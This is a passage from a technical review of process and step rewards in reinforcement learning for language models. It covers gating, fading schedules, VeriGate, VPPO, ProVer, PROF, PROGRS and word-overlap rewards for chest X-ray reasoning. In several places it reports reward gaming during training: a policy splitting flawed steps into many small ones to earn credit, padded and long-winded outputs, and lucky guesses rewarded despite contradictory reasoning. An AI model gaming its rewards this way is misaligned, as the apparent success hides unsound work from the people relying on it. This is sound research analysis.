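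The choice of checkpoint adds to the uncertainty. *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* reports results from the checkpoint with the highest test score over up to 2,000 training steps. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result, especially for runs whose scores fluctuate more.

Conditional step rewards also beat no step rewards in three further comparisons, by 4.5 points with GRPO, 5.8 points with REINFORCE++ and 3.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter model, so their benefit is fairly credible. The evidence that unconditional step rewards cause harm comes from a single comparison.

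Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison for CX-Mind. Their averages cover 41 scores, which mix accuracy, overlap between sets of diseases, and several measures of how closely a generated report resembles the original. These averages have no clear unit, and they weight report writing heavily because 25 of the 41 scores measure text similarity.

The 41 scores for unconditional thinking rewards average 55.5, not the 54.1 in the paper. Some of these scores also look wrong. For open diagnosis, accuracy and disease overlap are identical within each dataset, at 11.5 in one and 44.0 in the other. Two of the text scores for writing a report's conclusion almost exactly match those for a different writing task. The last column below leaves out all nine scores from open diagnosis and conclusion writing.

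| Rewards during reinforcement learning | Published average | Average of the other 32 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| Thinking rewards, unconditional | 54.1 | 61.4 |
| Thinking rewards, conditional | 56.9 | 63.8 |
| Thinking and intermediate-answer rewards, conditional | 58.2 | 64.5 |

The order stays the same, so the suspicious scores don't account for the result. But the result doesn't hold on every score. Compared with outcome rewards alone, unconditional thinking rewards did worse on 25 of the 41 scores, better on 14 and the same on two. They did better on all five measures of one report-writing task.

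Conditional thinking rewards alone improved the published average by only 0.2 points over outcome rewards alone, and that comparison is confounded because the outcome-only model trained on data without reference reasoning. Comparing conditional with unconditional thinking rewards is more useful. The conditional version leads by 1.4 points across all 41 scores after the correction and by 2.3 points on the smaller set.

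The two papers' results agree, but neither paper tests the gates one at a time. Both compare conditional runs, which use all three gates, with unconditional runs, which use none. *ReCode* and *H²R* varied only the answer gate, and a strict answer gate did best in both, so it could account for most of the benefit here too. A better test would keep the format and answer gates in every run and compare no progress gate, the real progress gate, and one that opens at random equally often. If the random gate did as well as the real one, measuring progress would have no value in itself.

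### Conditional payment or late payment

In the interleaved-reasoning paper, the model earned step rewards mostly early in training and less often later, although the paper describes its progress gate as a way of introducing them gradually. The paper concludes that a modest amount of step reward is enough. That may be right, but the timing also means that the successful runs did not withhold step rewards until the model had mastered the task.

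The paper attributes the decline to a rising accuracy threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the published rule, because a threshold that depends only on the previous batch rises no faster than accuracy. More attempts should also pass the answer gate as accuracy improves. The software may have used a stricter comparison than the formula, or something else may have changed during training. Either way, the results support giving step rewards conditionally much more than giving them late.

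The CX-Mind experiment is even weaker evidence about premature supervision, because its policy was well trained before reinforcement learning started. It had trained on medical text, more than two million questions about chest X-rays, and worked examples in the interleaved format. In the paper's comparison of training stages, this preparation raised the average score from 27.3 to 53.5. Reinforcement learning on outcomes then added only 3.2 points. Unconditional step rewards may have harmed this model, but not because it lacked basic skills.

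The 1.5-billion-parameter model is a better test case. Before training, it solved 9.7% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles and 19.5% of the MuSiQue questions when asked to reason step by step. Training with unconditional rewards left it 4.4 points lower on Knights and Knaves and 6.0 points lower on MuSiQue than training without step rewards, as the theory of premature supervision predicts. Confirming that explanation would also require evidence that the model's intermediate answers improved while its final answers got worse, which the accuracy figures can't provide. The paper also offers a different explanation, that the extra rewards make it unclear which part of an attempt deserves credit.

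The evidence about timing within an attempt is clearer. When the model finished all its reasoning before giving any intermediate answers, conditional step rewards raised average accuracy on four tests only from 31.7% to 33.1%. When it gave each answer as it went along, the same kind of reward raised the average from 34.6% to 44.9%. Intermediate answers may help mainly when later reasoning can build on them.

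### Rewards that fade

Some designers use the opposite schedule, with strong rewards for reasoning at first and weaker ones later. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SophiaVL-R1*, argue that outcome rewards are least informative at the beginning, when a weak model may reason well but get the answer wrong, or reason badly and get it right by luck. As the model improves, the final answer better reflects the quality of its reasoning, so the reasoning reward, which comes from a less reliable judge, can be given less weight.

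Their model answers questions about images. A second model reads its whole chain of thought and gives it a single score between 0 and 1, so this is not a step reward in the strict sense. The reward for an attempt is

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + 0.3\,\gamma\, e^{-s/T} R_{\text{thinking}}$$

where s is the current training step and T is the total number of steps, 1,500. The weight on the thinking score starts at 0.3 and falls to 0.11, or 37% of its starting value, so it never reaches zero.

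The factor γ measures trust in the judge for each question. It is 1 if the right attempts have an average thinking score at least as high as the wrong ones. Otherwise it is e raised to the right attempts' average minus the wrong attempts' average. If the right attempts average 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.7, γ is e^(−0.3), or about 0.74. This checks the judge's scores against the known answers and adds almost no computation. Unlike the progress gates, γ responds to bad judgements on the specific question.

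The next table gives scores in percent on six of the paper's seven benchmarks. The seventh uses a different scale.

| Thinking reward | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU | ChartQA | MMBench | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 45.3 | 58.0 | 87.2 | 83.4 | 65.6 |
| Constant | 67.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 65.0 |
| Fading | 70.2 | 47.8 | 60.0 | 87.8 | 83.7 | 65.2 |
| Fading, with trust factor | 71.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 | 88.5 | 85.4 | 66.7 |

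A constant thinking reward did worse than no thinking reward on five of these six benchmarks, while a fading one did better than none on five. In the ablations of conditional rewards, too, an unrestricted reward for reasoning hurt and a restricted one helped, but here the restriction increased as training went on.

However, fading both moves the reward towards the start of training and reduces the total amount. The average weight over the run is about 0.19, against 0.3 for the constant reward. The comparison doesn't include a run with a constant weight of 0.19, which would show whether the timing matters. Fan and colleagues also tried a linear decline over the same range of weights. It scored 70.2% on MathVista and 84.1% on MMBench, slightly below the exponential version, and they concluded that the exact shape matters less than the gradual reduction.

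A search-based system gave a different result. He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by looking things up. Besides a reward for the final answer, the model could earn up to 0.6 for the quality of its thinking, 0.3 for finding enough information and 0.3 for correcting a wrong first answer. Together these could exceed the maximum of 1 for the final answer. To stop the model from chasing them at the expense of accuracy, the researchers multiplied all three by

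$$a_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(t - 0.9T)/10}}$$

where t is the training step and T the total. This multiplier stays close to 1 for most of training. It is 0.95 about thirty steps before the 90% mark, 0.5 at the mark itself and 0.05 thirty steps after it.

This late drop was best or second best on each of four question sets. A constant weight was fairly stable but somewhat worse, and a straight-line decline did worst, with exact-match accuracy 2.35 points lower on average. He and colleagues suggest that the straight-line decline faded the extra rewards too early. In *SophiaVL-R1*, by contrast, the straight-line decline worked almost as well as the best schedule, and a constant reward did harm.

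The disagreement may be largely due to chance. The difference of 2.35 points in the search experiment is only slightly larger than its standard error, since three of the four question sets had 500 questions and the fourth had 125. The judges also differed. The judge that decided whether the search model had found enough information could see the recorded answer, which probably made its scores more reliable and gave less reason to phase them out. When to phase out step rewards may depend more on the quality of the judge than on how far training has progressed.

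As the model in the search experiment improved, more questions produced groups in which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong. When the researchers removed those questions, the full method averaged about 39% exact matches. Without this filter, the full method's training collapsed in the later stages and its average fell to about 16%, while a model trained only on outcomes reached about 34%.

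He and colleagues blame the noisy updates from uniform groups. With extra rewards, the judge's scores still drive the update for these groups, which could explain why the full method collapsed so much further. The evidence is only suggestive, since the two unfiltered runs also differed in how they weighted questions and penalised inconsistent scores, but step rewards may remain dangerous even after a policy becomes competent.

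Reducing the process reward's weight during training offers little protection here. When every response in a group gets the same outcome reward, GRPO's normalization cancels the weight unless it is exactly zero. In such groups, the final weight of 0.11 in *SophiaVL-R1* has the same effect as the initial 0.3.

### Closed questions before open ones

A designer can also change the order of the questions without changing the reward formula. CX-Mind trains for one pass through yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, then for two passes through open diagnosis, where the model must name the diseases itself. Li and colleagues argue that rewards on open questions are too rare for a model to learn efficiently at first. On closed questions, even a weak model is right fairly often, so both the outcome reward and the gated step rewards have something to reinforce.

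They tested this with outcome rewards only. Leaving out the closed questions lowered disease overlap on open diagnosis by 6.32%, almost as much as the 6.81% drop from leaving out the open questions. Training on closed questions evidently carries over to open ones. But each of these runs also had less training, and no run reversed the order or mixed the two kinds of question. The results support using both kinds, but they don't show that closed questions should come first.

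The progress gate doesn't help when training switches from multiple-choice to open questions. CX-Mind resets its moving average to zero at the switch, which makes sense because accuracy on multiple-choice questions and F1 on open diagnosis aren't comparable. But this makes step rewards available again from the first open batch, when the model has had the least practice at the new task.

One part of the ablation nearly tests early against late step rewards. Conditional thinking rewards without the bonus for correct intermediate answers gave an average of 56.9. Li and colleagues then added the bonus in one phase at a time, which gave averages of 57.1 and 56.8, though the paper's text and table caption differ on which average belongs to which phase. Adding the bonus in both phases gave an average of 58.2.

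## Failed attempts with good steps and right answers with bad steps

Rewarding steps only when the final answer is right leaves failed attempts without step feedback. If the policy fails every attempt at a question, it learns nothing from that question, even if one attempt went wrong only in the last line. Attempts that reach the right answer through bad reasoning also remain eligible for step rewards. Step scores are supposed to detect the bad reasoning, but they can do so only if they evaluate the reasoning itself.

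### Right answers from bad reasoning

The appendix to *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* includes an example from Knights and Knaves, a puzzle in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Five characters each make a statement, and the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model judges the characters one at a time. All five verdicts and the final answer match the recorded solution, and the caption presents the attempt as a success.

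The reasoning between the verdicts contradicts itself. The model writes that "Sebastian is a knight (since he always lies)", although anyone who always lies is a knave. It then calls Mia a knight "since she always lies" and concludes in the same sentence that she must be a knave. The reward compares only the tagged answers with the record, so in training this attempt could earn the full 3.5 points, the same as a flawless one.

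The recorded solution is also wrong for the puzzle as printed. It makes Sebastian and Ethan knights and Victoria a knave. But Sebastian says that Victoria is a knave if and only if Ethan is one, which would be false, and knights always tell the truth. The only consistent solution makes Sebastian a knave and Mia a knight. The mismatch may come from a misprint, but a policy that reasoned correctly from the printed text would fail the answer gate, while the contradictory attempt passes it.

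A multiple-choice example in the same appendix has a similar problem. The model correctly works out a gradient that matches option C but then chooses option A. The recorded answer is also A, although A counts one term twice.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, give an example from training data. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit, and the task is to find it in as few weighings as possible. The model starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Even if all the coins were genuine, this would put 3 grams against 8, so the conclusions the model draws from the tilt are baseless. It still gives the correct answer of two weighings.

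### Step scores only when every attempt fails

VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, addresses the first cost by using the PRM only when every attempt in a group fails. All other groups get the ordinary GRPO update. In a failed group, the software adds up the scores from each step to the end of the attempt and normalises these sums across the group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}$$

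Here r_{i,k} is the score of step k in attempt i. Suppose a group contains two failed attempts at the fraction problem, one that goes wrong in line 5 and another in line 2. The PRM gives 1 to every line before the mistake and 0 to the mistaken line and every line after it. The advantages are as follows.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 | Line 5 | Line 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong from line 5 | +2.34 | +1.58 | +0.82 | +0.06 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
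| Wrong from line 2 | +0.06 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

GRPO with outcome rewards would learn nothing from this group. VeriGate reinforces the correct lines and discourages the others, but line 4 gets almost no credit because no good lines follow it. If the PRM approved every line, the sums would count the remaining lines, so the update would favour long attempts.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the sums in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. A habit that raises every sum equally therefore brings no benefit, but padding one attempt still does.

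They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with answer checks | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, no gate | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without adding up later steps | 25.3% |
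| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate matters more than the method of assigning step credit. Even the product did better than GRPO when the gate limited it to failed groups, although it had ruined the model when it replaced answer checks.

VeriGate beats GRPO by 3.0 points for this model and 1.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter one. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of the relative change on each benchmark. The smaller model's score on one benchmark, AMC, rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. This is an 84% relative gain and accounts for more than two thirds of the 3.0 points.

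These averages don't show whether the policy learned to solve the questions it had always failed. A more direct test used 2,969 MATH questions on which every attempt still failed after one pass of GRPO. Training on these questions alone gave an average benchmark accuracy of 24.7% with VeriGate and 14.9% with GRPO, so step scores prevented much of the damage from training on them. But accuracy on the questions themselves stayed close to zero with both methods.

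The PRM's quality may be part of the reason. Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on harder sets, where many correct solutions scored low. VeriGate therefore uses the PRM on the questions where its scores are least reliable.

### Crediting the sound opening of a failed attempt

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the PRM only to find the first error in a failed attempt. Its method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), credits the steps before that error and penalises the rest. Unlike VeriGate, VPPO also does this in mixed groups.

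In a sample of 3,000 failed attempts, 88% began with at least one correct step, and the steps before the first error made up 34% of the attempt on average. To test whether these correct steps were useful, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 attempts at each of 30 competition problems, then sampled 32 continuations from the correct opening steps of each failed attempt. The continuations produced at least one right answer on eight problems that the model had failed in all 32 original attempts.

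However, the continuations gave the model up to 1,024 extra tries at each problem. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has an 85% chance of failing it 32 times in a row, but less than a 1% chance of failing it 1,024 times. The model might have solved some of the eight problems with the same number of fresh attempts.

VPPO gives every token of a correct attempt a value of 1. In a failed attempt, tokens in the credited opening get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The software averages these values over each attempt, averages the results over the group, and subtracts the group average from every token's value. The next table shows the advantages for a group of four when the credited opening makes up 40% of each failed attempt.

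| Right attempts in the group | Right attempt | Opening of a failed attempt | Rest of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| One | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Two | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Three | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

When every attempt fails, the policy still gets a signal. As more attempts succeed, the baseline rises and even sound opening steps get a negative advantage. Liu and colleagues found it better to set these negative advantages to zero for models that had already learned to follow instructions.

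For this, the PRM only needs to reliably find the boundary between the sound steps and the first error, so its scores don't have to be meaningful in themselves. VPPO treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error, because that threshold worked best on ProcessBench. Placing the boundary too early withholds credit from sound steps, as training on outcomes already does, while placing it too late gives the policy credit for an error.

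Crediting the whole opening also taught the policy to break a large step that contained an error into many small ones, so that more text came before the first mistake. Liu and colleagues then withheld credit from the last part of the opening, a stretch as long as the question. This greatly reduced the number of steps, but some correct work just before an error now gets the same penalty as the error.

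They compared VPPO with GRPO and two other uses of step judgements. One combines the average step score with the answer check, and the other rewards a failed attempt according to the share of its steps that come before the first error. Both give all tokens in an attempt the same advantage. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Mixed score | Share of sound steps | VPPO |
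|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

The gains over GRPO are modest, at 1.4 to 1.9 points, but they appear on all three models, and each training step takes only about 10% longer. The mixed score did worse than GRPO every time.

For Qwen3-8B-Base, the advantage on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination grew from 1.4 points with one try per problem to 6.6 points with 128 tries. This fits the idea that giving credit for sound early steps helps the model keep several ways of reaching a solution. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-4B, where the method did slightly worse than GRPO with 8 or 16 tries.

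A theorem in the paper suggests that giving credit for sound openings helps more on long problems. In a simplified tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths, the number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal policy grows exponentially with depth under outcome rewards, but only roughly in proportion to depth when sound openings earn credit.

### Testing a pivotal segment

A judge can also help without its scores entering the reward. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) present ProVer, a method for agents that take many turns in an environment, such as a simulated household or an online shop. ProVer has a judge propose which part of a successful attempt was decisive, then tests the proposal by sampling.

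ProVer works in three stages:

1. The judge, itself a language model, reads one successful attempt and searches the failed ones for recurring difficulties. It then picks a segment of up to four turns in the successful attempt that seems to have made the difference.
2. The software restores the environment to its state just before the segment and lets the current policy finish the task eight times. It does the same from the state just after the segment.
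3. If the success rate is higher after the segment than before it, the software adds the difference to the advantage of every token in the segment.

For example, suppose two of eight attempts succeed. ProVer uses a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the policy finishes the task two times out of eight when it starts from before the segment and six times out of eight when it starts from after it, the success rate rises by 0.5. Adding this to the advantage gives tokens in the segment 1.25, and the rest of the attempt keeps 0.75.

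ProVer applies only to groups with a success rate above zero and below one half, so it doesn't help with questions that the policy always fails. It also gives no credit to failed attempts, which serve only as a contrast. It helps with questions that the policy occasionally solves, where it lets the policy learn more from each success.

Eight continuations give a noisy estimate. If a useless segment leaves the chance of success at 25%, the second set of continuations will have more successes than the first about 39% of the time by luck. ProVer discards negative differences, so these errors don't cancel out. The judges' choices were still clearly better than chance: on a question-answering task with a search tool, between 58.5% and 72.4% of the segments proposed by different judges received a bonus, compared with 19.5% of randomly chosen ones.

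The table gives average scores on three agent tasks.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer uses | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Sampled continuations at fixed boundaries | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| Judge's labels used directly as credit | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Neither part of the method does as well alone. Giving GRPO extra attempts didn't improve it. When Jung and colleagues replaced the judge's proposals with random segments, the larger model averaged 59.7%, about the same as with GRPO. Using the judge's labels directly helped less than testing its proposals.

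The strongest judge tested, GPT-5.4, led to an average of 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. A judge that only has to suggest where to look may not need to be very strong. But the reported spread covers repeated evaluations rather than repeated training runs, so small differences between judges mean little. ProVer generated 2.4% to 16.8% more policy tokens per training step than GRPO, depending on the task.

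### Filtering out right answers with weak reasoning

None of these three methods penalises an attempt that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. VeriGate and VPPO give such an attempt the same credit as a sound one, and ProVer leaves the full GRPO advantage on the bad steps.

Ye and colleagues' process consistency filter (PROF) removes some of these attempts before the update. It samples more attempts than it needs and drops some to bring the numbers of right and wrong ones closer together. Among right attempts, it first drops those with the lowest average step scores, along with attempts that have only one step or far too many. According to the paper's abstract, it keeps wrong attempts with low step scores, but according to the method section, it drops wrong attempts at random.

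The reward GRPO uses depends only on whether the answer is right, not on the step scores, so a policy can't get a wrong answer rewarded by making its steps look better. It can still influence which of its right answers are used for training.

The balancing rule limits how many lucky guesses the filter can remove. Suppose the software samples eight attempts and keeps four. If six are right, it drops the four right ones with the weakest steps and keeps two right and two wrong. If only two are right, it keeps both and drops four wrong ones. So if a hard question gets only one right answer, that answer stays in the training data however bad its reasoning is.

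Ye and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine solutions with right answers that the filter had discarded on 500 problems. Claude found flawed reasoning in 30.1% of them, so by its standard about 70% were sound. Discarding sound solutions is tolerable because it only wastes attempts, whereas penalizing them would train the policy against them.

| Model | GRPO | Step scores mixed into the reward | PROF |
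|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |

These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Here too, mixing step scores into the reward did worse than ignoring them, although the same PRM was useful as a filter. The larger model improved on average, but its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination fell from 20.6% to 17.5%.

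### Tying step scores to the result

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* describes PROGRS, which adds a process bonus based on step scores to each attempt's GRPO advantage but restricts the bonus for wrong attempts. A right attempt keeps its full process score, while a wrong attempt's bonus depends on how far its process score is above or below the average for the wrong attempts in its group.

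In one example, the task is to maximise (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The model assumes that all four numbers are equal and answers 3/4, but the maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. Its reasoning is tidy and scores 0.736. The wrong attempts in its group have an average score of 0.643, so centring reduces its score to 0.093.

The process score also penalises sudden drops. The software divides the steps into blocks of three and reduces a block's score when the step scores within it vary. Three steps scored at 0.9 give a block score of 0.90, while steps scored at 1.0, 0.7 and 1.0 have the same average but give about 0.75. One doubtful step therefore lowers the score more than it would in a plain average.

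With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and eight attempts per question, PROGRS averaged 35.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 30.7% for outcome-only training. Without centring, the PROGRS average fell to 32.2%. The advantage was less clear for a 7-billion-parameter model. PROGRS averaged 42.1%, while one of the two outcome-only runs averaged 42.6%, partly because it scored 9 points higher on AMC.

PROGRS provides a training signal when all attempts fail, and it gives a smaller bonus to right answers with weak steps. But it never penalizes a right answer for its reasoning. If every attempt is right, the outcome advantages are zero and each attempt still gets a positive bonus, so training reinforces even a lucky guess, though less strongly than a well-reasoned answer.

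Conditional reward modelling ties steps to the result when training the grader. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to estimate h(t). This is the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has already done so. The reward for a step and the estimated chance that an attempt of T steps succeeds are

$$r_t = \log\bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr), \qquad S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr)$$

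The step rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance of success. If h is 0.02 for each of the first four lines of the fraction problem and 0.9 for line 5, where the mistake occurs, the rewards are about −0.02 for each of the first four lines and −2.30 for line 5. The mistake lowers the estimated chance of success from 92% to 9%.

No step can earn a positive reward, so padding can't increase the total. In the paper's experiments, policies trained with an ordinary PRM became long-winded and repetitive as their rewards rose and their accuracy fell, while the policy trained with conditional rewards remained stable. The reward does create a mild incentive to use fewer steps, since every extra step that is at all uncertain lowers the total.

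Zhang and colleagues trained the grader on the Math-Shepherd data and then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Step reward | Without answer checks | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PURE, which uses the lowest step score | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| PRIME, which updates its grader during training | – | 44.5% |
| Conditional reward model | 48.5% | 49.7% |

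The conditional model did almost as well without answer checks as with them, which would be useful for questions without known answers. However, about 70% of its 6.3-point lead over PURE in the first column comes from two competition tests with 30 questions each.

Conditional reward modelling does little about right answers with bad steps. Its training data treats every step of an attempt with a right answer as sound, so the grader learns to approve the steps of lucky guesses too. The method's definition of an error also excludes any false step from which the attempt can still reach the right answer.

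### The four cases compared

The table shows how each design treats the four combinations of right or wrong answers and good or bad steps. In a wrong attempt, "good steps" means sound reasoning before the first error.

| Design | Right answer, good steps | Right answer, bad steps | Wrong answer, good steps | Wrong answer, bad steps | What the step judge must do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer gate | Full credit and a step bonus | Full credit, smaller bonus | No step credit | No step credit | Rank right attempts |
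| VeriGate | Full credit | Full credit | Step credit only if the whole group fails | Blame for steps if the whole group fails | Score steps on questions the policy can't solve |
| VPPO | Full credit | Full credit | Partial credit up to the first error | Blame for nearly everything | Find the first error |
| ProVer | Extra credit for a tested segment | The same | Ordinary blame | Ordinary blame | Suggest promising segments |
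| PROF | Usually stays in the data | First to go if there are right attempts to spare | Ordinary blame, if it stays in the data | Ordinary blame, if it stays in the data | Rank right attempts by average score |
| PROGRS | Full credit and a large bonus | Full credit and a small bonus | Less blame than other failures | More blame than other failures | Rank attempts with the same outcome |
| Conditional reward model, no answer checks | Almost no penalty | A penalty only if the grader notices the flaw | A penalty mainly at the error | An early penalty | Estimate actual probabilities of error |

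ProVer depends least on its judge because sampled outcomes decide whether a proposed segment earns credit. The conditional reward model depends on its judge most when training includes no answer checks, because nothing else can correct a wrong estimate.

The main experiments with VeriGate, VPPO, PROF and PROGRS all used the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM to score mathematics written by Qwen models. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well the designs would work with a weaker PRM or in a different subject. VPPO changes only the treatment of failed attempts, while PROF mostly selects among those with right answers, so a designer could combine them to address both problems. But if both used scores from the same PRM, an error the PRM consistently missed could earn credit in a failed attempt and also pass the filter in one with a right answer.

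## Reference annotations as a stand-in for expert judgement

A program can test line 5 of the fraction problem by substituting a number for x, but testing a step such as "the left lung base looks hazy" requires someone to look at the image. Reinforcement learning produces far too many attempts for radiologists to examine each one, so designers of process rewards for chest X-rays compare the model's steps with what a radiologist wrote about the image when the patient was treated.

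That record is usually a routine radiology report with two main parts. The findings describe what the radiologist saw, and the impression gives the conclusion. The radiologist writes for other doctors who need an answer, so the report seldom contains all the reasoning behind the conclusion. Designers therefore have to construct reference steps from the report, usually with a language model.

### How GPT-4o wrote CX-Mind's reference reasoning

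Li and colleagues kept reports with clearly marked sections and findings of more than 120 tokens, since longer descriptions give more evidence to reason from. GPT-4o produced 42,828 chains of reasoning from these reports. CX-Mind was trained on half of the chains as worked examples before reinforcement learning.

GPT-4o had the diagnosis from the start. For open questions, it had to rephrase the radiologist's findings as its own observations of the image, then list the known diagnosis alongside one or two plausible but wrong ones. It then had to confirm or rule out each one and finish with only the known diagnosis.

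The resulting chains mix material of very different quality. The findings come from a radiologist who examined the image, but GPT-4o supplies the wrong alternatives and the arguments against them, which the radiologist may never have considered. The paper describes the reference text as verbatim from medical reports, but the instructions call for rephrasing, so the policy also earns reward for matching GPT-4o's wording.

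The reward can penalise sound reasoning because the alternatives in the reference chain are invented. Suppose the patient has pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) and the reference chain lists oedema and pneumonia as possible diagnoses. The policy instead lists oedema and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), and gives good reasons for ruling out atelectasis. The reward may compare that step with a passage about pneumonia. The policy also loses the bonus for intermediate answers, which requires all of them to match.

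Li and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations "might not reflect every nuance of expert radiological judgment". This wording is mild, since whole lines of argument in the reference may have no basis in expert judgement.

### Scoring by shared words

CX-Mind's reward for thinking combines BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L, which researchers developed for machine translation and summarisation. For a model's text of c words and a reference of r words, with m matching words and a longest shared series of ℓ words, the standard formulas are

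$$\text{BLEU-1} = \frac{m}{c}\,\min\!\left(1,\, e^{\,1 - r/c}\right), \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{c + r}$$

The second factor in BLEU-1 lowers the score of texts shorter than the reference. The next table shows the scores of four statements against the reference "There is no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lung). The last column uses CX-Mind's weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

| Model's statement | Agrees with the reference? | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | Combined |
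|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no pleural effusion. | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| There is pleural effusion. | no | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| No effusion is seen. | yes | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| The costophrenic angles are sharp. | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false statement scores far above both correct paraphrases. The last statement scores zero even though it gives the visual evidence, since fluid usually blunts the corners where the diaphragm meets the ribs. A missing "no" lowers the score even less in longer texts. Dropping it from a 20-word reference leaves a combined score of 0.97.

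CX-Mind's answer gate and its bonus for correct intermediate answers limit this problem. But among attempts that pass the gate, a step that reverses a finding can receive a higher reward than a correct step worded differently from the reference.

Comparisons with radiologists' judgements suggest that overlap measures carry a little information. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, assembled 30 cases in which three cardiothoracic radiologists agreed on how to rank candidate reports. ROUGE-L matched the radiologists' ranking in 2 cases and BLEU in 4. These cases are deliberately difficult, so the results are weak evidence of how often the measures fail on ordinary reports.

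In a more ordinary test, Baharoon and colleagues used 50 cases from ReXVal, a dataset in which six radiologists had counted the errors in candidate reports. Across four sets of candidates, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and the number of significant errors ranged from 0.54 to 0.67 in absolute value, where 1 would be perfect. Their own metric, which relies on a large language model, reached 0.61 to 0.71, so ROUGE-L was not far behind. BLEU varied much more, from 0.13 to 0.52. *ReEvalMed* (2025) questions validating metrics by their correlation with this one dataset, and results elsewhere are weaker.

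*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected error annotations on 208 studies with three candidate reports each. When all the reports were pooled, neither BLEU nor ROUGE correlated reliably with the number of significant errors. When only reports on the same study were compared, the correlation for BLEU was −0.15, so higher scores went with fewer errors, and this was unlikely to be chance. The best metric in that comparison reached only −0.20. GRPO also compares attempts at the same question, so the second analysis is more relevant to training. It suggests that an overlap reward favours reports with fewer significant errors on average, but with a great deal of noise.

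Overlap measures also seem better at detecting omissions than false statements. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), which concerns a type of CT scan, BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated at −0.45 to −0.48 with omissions and −0.32 to −0.36 with incorrect statements. This makes sense because leaving out a finding removes several matching words, while reversing one may change only one word.

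### Checking findings instead of wording

Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ChestX-Reasoner*, use a reward that depends on meaning. GPT-4o extracts the findings from the policy's reasoning and looks for each one in the radiologist's report. The factuality reward is

$$R_f = \frac{\text{stated findings that the report supports}}{\text{all stated findings}}$$

GPT-4o can detect paraphrases and negations, which removes the worst problems with relying on shared words. The remaining difficulty is how to score findings that the report doesn't mention. Fan and colleagues assume that radiologists often leave out normal observations but rarely miss abnormal ones. When the report doesn't mention something, they therefore count a statement that it is normal as correct and a statement that it is abnormal as wrong.

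Suppose a report mentions only an enlarged heart and a small effusion. The policy states four findings:

| Stated finding | In the report | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | yes | correct |
| No effusion | contradicted | wrong |
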